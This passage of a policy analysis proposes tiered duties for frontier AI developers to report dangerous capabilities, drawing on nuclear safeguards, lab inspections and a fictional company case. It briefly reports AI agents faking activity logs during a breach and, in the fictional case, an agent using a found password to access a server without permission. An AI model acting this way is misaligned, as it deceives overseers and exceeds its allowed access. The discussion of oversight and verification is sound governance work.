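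The alternative is to report when the company can no longer rule the capability out. OpenAI did this publicly with Astra's cyber capabilities, saying it had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out" the critical level in its framework. But once models are strong enough, a company may never be able to rule the capability out again. It would then have to file the same report for every later model, and the government would learn little from these reports. A tiered duty would help. The company would send a short notice when it can first no longer rule a capability out, and a full report when it has positive evidence of the capability or when the capability rises substantially.

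### The companies' own thresholds

The largest developers have published thresholds for biological weapons and for automated AI research. The table gives the versions in force in 2025, and its biology entries follow the Frontier Model Forum's summary.

| Company | Biological weapons | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help to people with basic scientific training; at a higher level, substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes | Replacing an entry-level remote researcher; at a higher level, two years of normal AI progress in one |
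| OpenAI | Meaningful help to novices with known threats; at a higher level, enabling an expert to create a highly dangerous new one, or making a threat without human intervention | Value equal to a mid-career research engineer for every researcher; at a higher level, fully automated AI research |
| Google DeepMind | Significant help to someone with few resources, greatly increasing their ability to cause mass casualties | AI progress much faster than in the past; separately, replacing any Google team that works on improving AI |

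All three companies have since revised their frameworks. Anthropic now has separate thresholds for known (CB-1) and novel (CB-2) chemical and biological weapons. In an announcement it updated in April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) added "tracked capability levels" in some domains alongside its critical levels. OpenAI still tracks AI self-improvement as one of three areas in its *Preparedness Framework*, and has published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* with risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control.

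The descriptions leave a lot to judgement. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that words such as "significant" have no agreed meaning. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's lower biological threshold could refer to a model that enables 0.01% of novices or one that enables all of them. If 10,000 novices tried, one would succeed in the first case and all 10,000 in the second.

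Another reason the research thresholds are hard to apply is that they mostly describe a model's effect on the company, which is difficult to measure even from inside. OpenAI knows how often agents complete delegated tasks, but that doesn't show whether the agents are worth as much as an extra engineer for each researcher. A threshold of two years' progress in one year is clearer in principle, but a company can confirm that it has been met only after much of the year has passed.

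The companies' promises to notify governments cover less than their thresholds do. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to notify a US government body if a model needed more than the company's standard protections. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, provides for published risk reports, with redactions and external review. Under its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to inform the authorities if a model reached a critical level and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. Like any threshold that counts safeguards, this one lets a company stay silent if it trusts its own protections. OpenAI's governance framework covers external reporting under its response to critical safety incidents, and model reporting in a separate section.

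Voluntary frameworks like these served as a foundation for the frontier AI rules in California, New York and the EU, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Lawmakers could start from the companies' thresholds when writing a reporting duty, but they would have to replace "significant" with a criterion a regulator can check.

### Claude Fable 5: safeguards without a crossed threshold

A developer sometimes adds protections before it has decided that a model has crossed a threshold. In the system card (a developer's published account of a model's tests and safeguards) for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic concluded that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It still added protections against both kinds of risk. In 2025, it had also released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections although it was unsure whether the model required them.

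This was sensible because the evidence was ambiguous and the possible harm was very large. But a duty to report at CB-2 would not have required the company to report the risk of novel weapons, even though it took that risk seriously enough to act on it.

A developer can report its decision to add safeguards without anyone having to settle whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. The decision has a date and leaves records. A rule could require the developer to notify the government when it applies safeguards designed for a threshold to a model it has not judged to be over that threshold. The main danger is that the developer might delay the safeguards to avoid the notice. This would be less likely if the notice were short and confidential and did not by itself delay the model's release.

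Fable's release also shows what can happen without a settled procedure. SecureBio says the government learned through informal talks of worries that users could get round the model's safeguards. The Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using Fable, and the company withdrew the model worldwide. The department later lifted its restrictions. An earlier report on the capability and the planned safeguards might not have prevented the dispute, but it would have given officials more information to work from.

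### Proposals to report capabilities directly

In 2024 two groups of researchers proposed that developers report dangerous capabilities even if those capabilities had not caused harm. Kolt and colleagues wanted developers to report evidence of dual-use biological or cyber abilities, deception, weapons development and power-seeking, among other things. Governments, other developers and independent experts would receive the reports, but only governments would see commercially sensitive details such as upcoming training runs. A developer would receive its competitors' safety information only if it contributed its own. This condition gives companies a reason to take part, but sharing reports with competitors also tells more people about a dangerous ability they could misuse or leak.

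In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) instead based their proposal on how security researchers report software flaws. A "finder", such as a developer or an outside researcher, would send evidence of a capability to a government coordinator. The coordinator would pass important reports to "defenders", mainly agencies responsible for the threatened area, before the public heard about them. If a developer found that an unreleased model could break into a type of industrial control system, the coordinator could bring in the people who protect those systems in time to fix the flaws.

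This proposal suits cyberattacks better than biology. Defenders can often repair software within weeks, so even short notice is valuable. Developing a new vaccine or stockpiling protective equipment usually takes much longer, so biological capabilities need a lower reporting threshold or an earlier trigger.

The experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed also widely agreed that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Vague definitions can lead companies to report too much, because they fear liability for omissions, or too little, because they fear that a report outside the definition will have no legal protection.

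The proposal's working definition came from the 2023 US executive order, which also required developers to send the government the results of safety tests on the largest models. This requirement was the closest the United States had come to mandatory capability reporting. The order was revoked seven months after the proposal appeared, and the state laws that followed focused on incidents.

### What the law requires

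None of the enacted laws in California, New York or the EU requires a developer to promptly report the discovery of a catastrophic capability if no incident has occurred. California and New York do require regular summaries of risks from internal use. A dangerous capability could appear in one of these, but its discovery doesn't change when the summary is due.

The EU's AI Act bases its two-week notice requirement on a model's general ability. The requirement formally applies to models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model has them. A provider could notify the Commission about a model in January and find in June that the model can help a novice make a pathogen, which the January notice would not have mentioned.

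The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill by Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the US House on 25 June 2026, would fill this gap. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), developers would have seven days from discovery to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department. The department would have to inform congressional leaders of the most serious incidents within 48 hours. It would also decide which models to cover and set the thresholds after consulting developers and other experts.

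Seven days is a reasonable deadline for a full report but long for a first notice. The bill's value would depend mostly on thresholds that don't exist yet. If Commerce adopted the companies' wording, developers could spend months deciding whether help was "significant" before the seven days began.

Three larger proposals would give the government other ways to learn about capabilities. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator within Commerce, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, which would help little with dangers that arise during internal use. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies, where they could see a result without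 waiting for a report, but most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. None of the three was law in early December 2026.

### A tenfold rule for AI

The EcoHealth condition is attractive as a model for AI because it depends on a change from a known starting point. A developer could apply it without an agreement on exactly how much ability is catastrophic. But the developer would have to settle the baseline, the scale and the test, which the grant left unclear or changed along the way.

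The developer should compare each new model with the last one it reported, as it would for gradual changes to an internal model. Comparing each model only with its immediate predecessor would miss a large increase made in small steps. If each model is three times as capable as the one before, no such comparison ever shows a tenfold increase, although the third successor is 27 times as capable as the original.

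Some companies instead measure uplift against a fixed year. OpenAI's 2025 threshold used 2021 tools as the baseline, and Anthropic's used 2023 online resources. A fixed baseline keeps the standard from drifting as tools improve, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that it may become too rigid. It also stops distinguishing between models once they all far exceed it. A developer could use both baselines, measuring the change since the last reported model and the total uplift over the fixed year.

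The choice of scale matters even more. In the earlier example of a cyberattack with fifty consecutive steps, suppose a new model raises the chance of success on each step from 90% to 95%.

| Measure | Last reported model | New model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on each step | 90% | 95% | 1.06 times |
| Average steps per mistake | 10 | 20 | 2 times |
| Completed attacks | 0.5% | 7.7% | 15 times |

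The same improvement can be trivial when measured by success on each step and well over the limit when measured by completed attacks. Success on each step can't rise tenfold from 90%, so a tenfold rule on that scale would never trigger. Completed attacks are closer to what the government cares about, and a relative rule has an advantage there because it would require a report at 7.7%, long before a 50% threshold would.

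Small success rates are expensive to measure, however. If a developer ran 200 complete attempts with the older model, there would be about a 36% chance that none succeeded, and a tenfold limit can't be set from a rate of zero. The developer could treat every rate below 1% as 1%. A report would then require a success rate above 10%, or above 3% if the limit were threefold. This minimum would also prevent reports about a tenfold rise from one negligible risk to another.

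A tenfold limit is probably too high for AI in any case. A measure that doubles every four months takes about 13 months to rise tenfold but only about six to triple. NIAID chose its limit for viruses that it expected to grow no faster than their parent viruses. AI developers expect their models to improve, so they need a limit that reflects the pace of improvement.

The choice of test could also decide the outcome, as it did for the chimeras, which grew poorly in cells but well in mice. An AI model may fail when it can only answer questions but succeed when it has a computer, tools and many attempts. The developer should therefore test the old and new models under the same conditions, with refusals removed and the best available tools. If better tools become available, it should retest the old model with them, or it won't know whether the model or the tools caused an increase in capability.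 It should still report a large increase caused by tools, because the danger is just as real.

A developer that found a threefold rise could object, as EcoHealth did, that the test was only a proxy, that there were too few trials, or that it had mentioned the result in a routine report. The rule should name the measurement and the number of trials in advance, and count the deadline from when the first analysis shows a result above the limit. The developer could then send its doubts with the report and rerun the test afterwards.

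## Whether reports can be checked: inspection, incentives and secrecy

Even a rule that names the measurement, the number of trials and the deadline works only if someone other than the developer can repeat the measurement. NIH never settled its dispute with EcoHealth because the laboratory notebooks stayed in Wuhan. If a duty to report starts at a 10% success rate and nobody else can run the test, a developer that measures 11% can report 9%. An honest developer needs a check too, since it may miss its own mistakes.

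### How inspectors check a state's figures

The IAEA's model agreement allows inspectors to examine a plant's records, measure the nuclear material themselves, and check that the operator's instruments work and are correctly calibrated.

Measuring everything on every visit would take too long, so the IAEA uses seals and cameras to keep track of material it has already measured. Some seals contain a battery-powered circuit that monitors a loop of cable and logs each opening. Others have no electronics, and inspectors identify them by a number and unique markings. If inspectors measured a container in January and find its seal intact in June, they can rely on the January figure, but if the seal is broken they have to measure again.

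A state could move the same material between two plants so that inspectors count it twice. The IAEA calls this "borrowing" and counters it by inspecting both plants at nearly the same time, or by arriving at random with little notice. For random inspections of fuel plants, the operator sends its figures to a secure electronic mailbox almost as soon as it records them, so it commits to them before it knows whether inspectors will come to check.

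The IAEA can also compare different states' reports, because a report of an inventory change names both the sender and the recipient. If one state reports shipping 50 kg and another reports receiving 45 kg, the IAEA can ask both about the difference before it visits either. This doesn't help if the states collude or if neither reports the shipment. To find undeclared activity, the IAEA depends more on satellite images, trade records, scientific papers and information that other governments volunteer, such as export licences they have refused.

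When records don't match each other or what inspectors see, the IAEA notes a discrepancy. It may class a more serious problem as an anomaly. Anomalies include refused access, tampering with seals, and failure to meet a safeguards objective "regardless of the reason", so a state can't avoid an adverse finding by preventing the inspection. AI law could likewise treat a refused test or a gap in a company's logs as a finding, without requiring the regulator to prove that the company was hiding a dangerous model.

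### Iran since June 2025

The IAEA had good figures for Iran's uranium until 13 June 2025, when Israel began bombing the country's nuclear sites. The IAEA estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it, and the agency estimated the rest from operating records. At 60% enrichment, the stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The 8 kg of uranium that inspectors had not verified amounts to about a fifth of a significant quantity.

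The IAEA stopped its inspections that day. Iran suspended cooperation by law in July, agreed on new inspection procedures in September and cancelled the agreement in November. By June 2026 the agency could not give the size, composition or location of the stock. The significant quantity was still clearly defined, but nobody outside Iran could measure Iran's material against it.

Other sources of information have only partly replaced inspection. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The images could not show what the vehicles were carrying. The agency and Western governments believe that most of the stock is intact, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*, but no measurement has confirmed this.

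Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing prevented them. Seventeen months later, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks on such highly enriched material. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that in November Iran refused to discuss inspections while the United States was threatening further attacks. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September, but they still had no access to the bombed sites. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany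 accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited the IAEA's view that no technical obstacle remained. Iran's fear of attack is reasonable, since Israel and the United States bombed sites it had declared. But the IAEA holds that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, and an exception for states under threat would remove inspections when other governments most need them.

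Enforcement has been slow. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 over undeclared nuclear material and activities. The IAEA's statute requires the board to report such a finding to the UN Security Council, but the board held off for more than a year to give Iran time to cooperate, according to the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). On 9 September 2026, the board voted to report Iran. Sanctions are unlikely because Russia and China can veto them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

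The old measurements of Iran's uranium are still useful, because governments know how much they have to find, and the stock can't grow unless Iran has a working enrichment plant. An AI company's last verified test would become outdated much faster. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on some research tasks in seven months, so a regulator that lost access for 17 months would know very little about the company's newest models.

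### Laboratory inspections and accident counts

US laboratories that hold select agents receive frequent inspections. The Federal Select Agent Program, which the CDC and APHIS run together, had 230 registered institutions at the end of 2024 and carried out 196 inspections that year. It suspended no registrations but referred 14 matters to the FBI. In 2025 the programme took an average of 19 working days to issue an inspection report.

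The programme also counts the thefts, losses and releases that laboratories report. HHS and USDA told Congress that they had received 83 such reports between February 2003 and the end of 2006, or about 21 a year. In 2018 laboratories reported 193 releases, eight losses and no thefts, a total of 201, according to an official letter that the campaign group Judicial Watch obtained.

Laboratories may have reported more of their accidents or defined a release more broadly, since they are unlikely to have become nine times as dangerous in that time. Most of the incidents were probably minor, as the programme knows of no deaths among laboratory workers, and no illness among the public, from regulated work since 2003. If better reporting explains much of the rise, many early accidents went unreported.

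In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, from a select agent. The university did not report it until the following year, after a watchdog group had asked for its records. The CDC then suspended the university's select agent research, and the university later paid a $1 million penalty.

Staff can also report problems confidentially to government inspectors general. In 2024, when 8,902 people had approval to handle select agents, the inspectors general received one such report. That could mean laboratories were following the rules, or that staff didn't know about the system or didn't trust it.

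Some laboratories are outside all these checks. A company that uses its own money to modify an unlisted virus may not be covered by either the select agent rules or the 2026 policy on dangerous experiments, and its accidents won't appear in the programme's figures. AI developers are in much the same position, since they are mostly privately funded and no inspectorate visits them.

### What an outsider can check at an AI company

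Kwon and Casper point out that NRC inspectors at nuclear plants have access to monitoring data, whereas AI regulators cannot reliably find out which internal models a company has or what those models can do. Outsiders do have some ways to check.

| What an outsider can check | What it reveals about internal models | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Size and power use of data centres | The most computing the company could have done there | Training, research agents and customer service all use power |
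| Tests by independent evaluators | What one version can do under given conditions | The company usually chooses the version and the access |
| Stored logs | When people or agents began using a model, and for what | Staff or agents may alter them |
| Disclosures by staff | Unreported models, cancelled tests, ignored warnings | Someone must notice the problem and take a personal risk |
| Repeats of the developer's own tests | Whether the reported scores are accurate | Both sides may overlook the same skill |

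Power use puts an upper limit on how much computing a data centre can do. Suppose a data centre draws 100 megawatts and each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. The site can run about 71,000 chips. If each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they could complete 10^26 operations in about 40 days. But a company that finds a better training method can build a stronger model on the same site without using more electricity.

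Large data centres are easy to find, and Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that relatively few of them hold most of the world's AI computing power. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but only a few are needed to run it afterwards. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on one ordinary drive. Outsiders are therefore much more likely to notice a dangerous model being trained than to find a copy of it. Barnett adds that it may be impossible to prove that a company has deleted every copy.

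AI regulators could match records as the IAEA does with shipments. A cloud provider would report how much computing it had rented to a developer, and the developer would report how much it had used. If the provider's figure was five times higher, the developer would have to explain the difference. A company that owns all its data centres has no cloud provider to report on it, although its chip suppliers and electricity company have some of the same information.

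Independent tests give the most direct evidence of capability, but the evaluator has to know that the model it tested is the one staff are using. A developer can calculate a hash, a short code derived from all of a model's weights, which changes if anyone alters a single number. If the evaluator records the hash of the model it tested, and the company logs the hash of every model in use, a regulator can check whether they match. Like a seal, a hash can show that a declared model has not changed but can't reveal an undeclared one. A company that trains a model further every day will also produce a new hash every day. The new hash shows that the model has changed, but not that it has become more dangerous.

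Logs are useful only if the people and agents they describe can't edit them. OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs during the Hugging Face breach, so a company should keep a copy that its agents can't access.

An outside team that repeats some of the developer's tests should choose a random sample and add the tests with results closest to the threshold. Suppose a developer has reported 200 results and falsified 20 of them. A team that repeats 20 of the tests at random has about an 89% chance of picking at least one with a false result. If the developer falsified only the one result that would have required a report, the chance is 10%.

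Staff may notice things that no instrument records, such as a manager cancelling a test when early results look bad. But automated research leaves fewer people to notice them. Barnett discusses regular interviews with researchers as a way to enforce limits on AI research, and expects measures aimed at human researchers to be far less effective once AI systems can do the research.

### Trust and verification in California

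California's SB 53 relies mostly on information from the companies themselves. In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to implement the law. According to the report, lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act too early and leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to help by producing evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies verify their claims.

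SB 53 relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. Kwon and Casper, writing in January 2026, found no independent verification mechanism in the law. Singer and colleagues acknowledge that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The federal SAFE AI Act would go further by placing government evaluators inside companies.

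Singer and colleagues also say that California will have to respond to recursive self-improvement, which they define as AI fully automating AI research. They warn that this could cause an intelligence explosion, a very rapid and self-reinforcing rise in capability. Inspectors should start checking before full automation, while people still make many of the research decisions and can explain them. Research could speed up a great deal before AI fully automates it, as METR argued about Anthropic, and a regulator would need earlier measurements to recognise the change.

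### The incentive not to test

A company that must report only the dangers it finds has a reason not to look for them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model has a 20% chance of exceeding a capability threshold. A thorough test costs $2 million and is always accurate, and a report costs the company $50 million in delays and extra scrutiny. Testing then has an expected cost of $12 million ($2 million plus 20% of $50 million), while not testing costs nothing.

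One remedy is to make companies liable for what they should have known. Suppose an untested dangerous model has a 5% chance of leading to a successful claim against its developer. Since only one model in five is dangerous, the company expects to pay 1% of the penalty each time it skips a test. Testing would be cheaper only if the penalty exceeded $1.2 billion. Some catastrophes would cost far more than that, but raising the penalty beyond what a company can pay gives it little extra reason to test.

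A duty to test on a schedule needs a much smaller penalty, because a missing test is easy to notice. If the regulator detects 90% of missed tests, a fine of about $13.4 million is enough.

The company could still satisfy the schedule with a poor test. If a $500,000 test found only a quarter of dangerous models, its expected cost would be $3 million, which is $9 million less than the thorough test's. The law would therefore have to set a minimum standard for elicitation, and outside teams would have to repeat some of the tests. Liability also helps, since a company that ran a careless test could still be liable for what a careful one would have found.

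Protection for early reporters, such as the safe harbours that GovAI recommends trying, lowers the cost of reporting. If a report cost a company $10 million instead of $50 million, the expected cost of thorough testing would fall from $12 million to $4 million, and a poor test would save only $3 million. The protection should cover the report but not any harm the model later causes, or a company could file a report and then carry on carelessly.

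These figures leave out how testing benefits the company. The company also wants to avoid disasters and may need the results to improve its model, so its incentive to avoid testing is probably weaker in practice. That incentive will be strongest when the company is competing closely with a rival and a delay would be expensive.

Whistleblower rights help most when a company has tested a model and hidden the result. SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It may not cover an engineer who runs the company's computers, even though that engineer may be the first to notice an unreported model. Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower protection in the New York law as signed in December 2025. A wider law could protect anyone, including contractors, who reports a skipped test or an unreported model. Whistleblowers should not have to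 show that the model is dangerous, since few of them would have access to the test results.

The best combination is probably a duty to test on a schedule, occasional outside tests, and protection for those who report early. Liability and whistleblowers can deal with some of the cases the schedule misses.

### When a report gives something away

A report on a dangerous capability may help someone misuse it. If a company describes the prompts that led its model to break into a power grid's control system, anyone who obtains the report can try them. Even if the report omits technical details, rivals who read it learn that the capability is possible, and thieves learn which model to steal.

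Iran makes a similar complaint about nuclear information. After the United States offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme, Iran wrote to the IAEA that such information must not be "disclosed, misused or exploited", according to Associated Press.

The IAEA has formal rules for protecting states' secrets. The Model Additional Protocol requires it to have procedures for handling confidential information, conditions of employment that bind its staff to secrecy, and a process for dealing with breaches. A state can also ask for managed access, which lets it shield commercial secrets and information that would help others build weapons, as long as inspectors can still do their work. Under the 1972 model agreement, inspectors can examine especially sensitive design information on the state's premises, so the state doesn't have to send it to Vienna.

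These rules don't keep everything secret. On 13 November 2026, the day the IAEA circulated a confidential report on Iran to member states, Reuters and the Associated Press both described it. The report was a summary and did not contain the inspectors' raw data. An AI regulator should expect anything it sends to many officials to become public.

AI companies have no single channel with comparable rules. California has a confidential channel for summaries of internal risk and exempts incident reports from its public-records law. The federal reporting system that the Super Intelligence Force promised in October is still under development. Officials heard about the weaknesses in Fable's safeguards through informal talks. Such talks are quick and involve few people, but there may be no agreed record of what the company disclosed and no rules about who else may be told.

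A company could limit the danger by splitting its report in two. A short notice would identify the model, the type of danger, the date of the finding and whether staff were still using the model. The regulator's specialists would then read the prompts and detailed results at the company's offices, without taking copies. The government could publish the number of notices each year, as it does for releases of select agents. But there are so few frontier developers that even a yearly total might reveal which company had filed a notice, so the government may have to delay publication or combine several years.

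## The triggers applied to one AI development programme

Earlier examples tested one trigger at a time, which makes the triggers hard to compare. The case below applies all of them to one company over twelve months. The company and its figures are fictional.

### An invented year

The company trained its base model before the year began. It now improves the model through reinforcement learning and better tools, and its agents do a growing share of that work. By the end of the year, all the training together has taken 4 × 10^25 operations.

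Every month the company gives the newest internal version of its model a 280-task cyberattack test like the one in the earlier example, with the same standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. The model also attempts 200 complete attacks on copies of real networks. At the start of the year the company gives the government a fixed forecast that the test score will start at 20% and rise by 2 percentage points a month.

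Suppose a model has a catastrophic capability if it can score 70% with the best prompts and tools. The monthly test uses weaker tools, which lower its scores by an average of 12 points. Nobody knows this until month 8, when an outside team retests the model with better tools. The company can't see the "real ability" column, which shows what a perfect test would have found.

| Month | Forecast | Monthly score | Running sum | Complete attacks, out of 200 | Real ability | Event |
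|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 22% | 0.17 | 1 | 32% | |
| 2 | 22% | 19% | 0 | 1 | 34% | |
| 3 | 24% | 27% | 0.50 | 2 | 36% | |
| 4 | 26% | 25% | 0 | 1 | 38% | Agents start choosing experiments |
| 5 | 28% | 30% | 0.17 | 2 | 42% | |
| 6 | 30% | 38% | 2.33 | 3 | 46% | |
| 7 | 32% | 40% | 4.50 | 4 | 50% | |
| 8 | 34% | 41% | 6.33 | 5 | 54% | Outside retest scores 53% |
| 9 | 36% | 50% | 10.50 | 8 | 58% | |
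| 10 | 38% | 47% | 13.00 | 13 | 62% | Minor incident |
| 11 | 40% | 55% | 17.50 | 20 | 66% | |
| 12 | 42% | 60% | 23.00 | 31 | 70% | Dangerous level |

In month 4 the company lets agents choose and start experiments without a person's approval. From the next month the model improves by 4 points a month, twice the forecast. In month 10 an agent finds an administrator's password in a log and uses it to access a server without permission. Staff stop it within an hour, and the company loses nothing.

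### When each trigger leads to a report

The compute trigger, set at 10^26 operations, never takes effect. The EU's lower threshold would have required a notice about the base model, but that notice would not have covered cyberattacks. PRCP (2024), a research centre in Prague, warned in a policy brief that a "significant quantity" of compute would keep changing. A limit on pretraining loss, the measure that Kaplan discusses, would not help either, because this company makes its gains through reinforcement learning.

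The plan trigger takes effect first, in month 4, eight months before the dangerous level is reached. But the company would have sent the same report even if all the agents' experiments had failed.

The running sum of gaps between score and forecast passes its limit of 4 in month 7, with five months left. A rule that looked at each score separately, and required a gap of three standard deviations, would have waited until month 9. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives an approximation for the average number of tests between false alarms:

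(e^(2k(h + 1.166)) − 2k(h + 1.166) − 1) / 2k²

Here k, the allowance for ordinary error, is 0.5, and h is the limit. The result is about one false alarm every 338 monthly tests, or every 28 years.

In a simpler comparison, Anthropic fitted a straight line to eight results on its capability index, according to a statement quoted in a discussion of *Over eight months of progress in two*. The line rises by about 13.6 points a year. Claude Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it, which is less than a month's progress and within the normal error. A developer that added a result to the running sum only when it released a model would have few chances to notice a change during the year, so the sum also needs results from tests of internal versions.

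The relative-growth trigger compares the share of attacks the model completes with its share in the first month. With the 1% minimum baseline suggested earlier, a threefold limit requires a report once the model completes more than 3% of attacks. The model passes this limit in month 9, when it completes eight of 200 attacks (4%). A tenfold limit would have delayed the report until month 12.

The minor incident would not count under California's law, because nobody was hurt and the model did not deceive its developer. It would count under a near-miss rule if the password was the server's only barrier, and the report would give two months' warning. Getting that warning depends partly on luck, because if an agent has a 3% chance each month of finding an exposed password, a company whose model never improved would still have a 31% chance of reporting such an incident within a year.

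The fixed capability threshold performs badly. The model's uncorrected monthly scores stay below 70% all year. After the retest, the company can add the 12-point difference between 53% and 41% to later scores, but the corrected score does not pass 70% until month 12.

A better rule requires the company to report once it can no longer rule out a score of 70%. The corrected score combines three noisy results, so its standard deviation is 3 × √3, or about 5.2 points. To be 95% confident that the model is below the threshold, the company needs a margin of about 8.5 points. In month 9 the corrected score is 62%, so the upper limit is 70.5% and the company has to report.

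### If research goes twice as fast

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff who worked on *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. Suppose the fictional company's research doubles in speed after month 4, while the test errors and the dates of the retest and the incident stay the same. Real ability then rises by 8 points a month and reaches 70% in month 8.

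| Trigger | Original case: month and lead time | Doubled pace: month and lead time | Chance of a report within a year if capability stays flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10^26 | Never | Never | None |
| Plan: agents choose experiments | 4; 8 months | 4; 4 months | Certain |
| Running sum above 4 | 7; 5 months | 6; 2 months | About 3% |
| Threefold rise in complete attacks | 9; 3 months | 7; 1 month | 5% or less |
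| Company cannot rule out 70% | 9; 3 months | 8; none | Almost none |
| Near miss | 10; 2 months | 10; 2 months late | About 31% |
| Tenfold rise in complete attacks | 12; none | 8; none | Almost none |
| Corrected score of 70% | 12; none | 9; 1 month late | Almost none |

The last column assumes that the company still lets agents choose experiments and has forecast a flat score.

The rule about ruling out 70% loses all its lead time because the outside retest is still due in month 8. Until then the company relies on scores that are 12 points too low. In month 7 the monthly test gives 52%, so the company believes the model is well below 70%, although its real ability is already 62%. By the time the outside team tests the model, it is already dangerous, but chance error produces a score of 69%, one point below the fixed threshold.

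The company could avoid much of this by retesting whenever an alarm opens. At the doubled pace, the retest would come in month 6 and score about 53%. The monthly scores would have risen by about 10.5 points a month since month 4, so the company would estimate that it has 1.6 months left. That is close enough to the true figure of two months to be useful.

Monthly testing also detects small changes too slowly. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, compares the two kinds of alarm using a slightly higher limit for the running sum. If results shift by one standard deviation and stay there, a running sum takes 10.4 tests on average to detect the change, while a rule that judges each result alone takes 43.9. With one test a month, even the running sum would take more than ten months on average.

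The same chapter describes a "head start", in which the analyst begins the sum at half its limit when a change is likely. This cuts the average delay before an alarm from 10.4 tests to 6.35, but causes a few more false alarms. The fictional company could have given its sum a head start in month 4, when agents took over choosing experiments. In the original case, the alarm would have come in month 6 instead of month 7.

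### A tiered duty with deadlines based on the time left

The useful parts of these triggers apply at different stages. A planned change comes earliest but is weak evidence of danger. An alarm is stronger evidence, and being unable to rule out the capability is stronger still. A tiered reporting duty can use all three.

An AI regulator could base its deadlines on the estimated time before the model reaches the dangerous level, much as the IAEA uses conversion times. The company would divide the gap between the model's score and the threshold by the score's recent monthly rise, using the retest score if it has one. The regulator would make the same calculation, and the shorter estimate would apply.

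Suppose that retesting, investigating an alarm and writing the full report may each take at most an eighth of the time left. Together they take at most three eighths, which leaves the government at least five eighths.

| Situation | Estimated time left | Limit for each step | Time left for the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1, using the forecast | 24 months | 3 months | At least 15 months |
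| Month 7, after an immediate retest | 4 months | About 2 weeks | At least 2.5 months |
| Month 6 at the doubled pace, after an immediate retest | 1.6 months | About 6 days | At least 1 month |

The choice of an eighth is a judgement. A government that needed longer to respond would choose a smaller share, but this more sensitive limit would produce more false alarms.

The resulting duty has three tiers:

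| Tier | What starts it | Deadline | How sure the company must be | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled report | The calendar, or approval of a new research role for AI | Every three months, or an eighth of the time left if that is shorter; planned changes on the day of approval | No finding needed; the company sends its scores and fixed forecast | The regulator's technical staff |
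| Alarm notice | A running sum above its limit, a threefold rise in complete attacks, or the failure of the only barrier | A call within 24 hours; a retest and explanation within an eighth of the time left, and never more than two weeks | One result beyond a limit set in advance | The regulator's duty officer, who arranges an outside retest |
| Urgent notice | The company cannot rule out that the model has the capability, or will have it before the next test | A call the same day; a full report within an eighth of the time left, and never more than a week | Less than 95% confidence that the model is below the threshold, or one verified success at a catastrophic task | The head of the regulator and the agencies that protect the threatened systems |

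The urgent notice needs a same-day call because the time left, and therefore one-eighth of it, may be zero. The full report still needs a few days because someone has to record what the model did and under what conditions. If the estimate leaves less than a day for the full report, the one-week maximum should apply, with telephone updates until then.

An alarm notice goes to few people because most alarms will have innocent causes. An urgent notice about cyberattacks should also reach the people who can repair or disconnect vulnerable systems. For a biological capability, it would go to the health department instead of those people.

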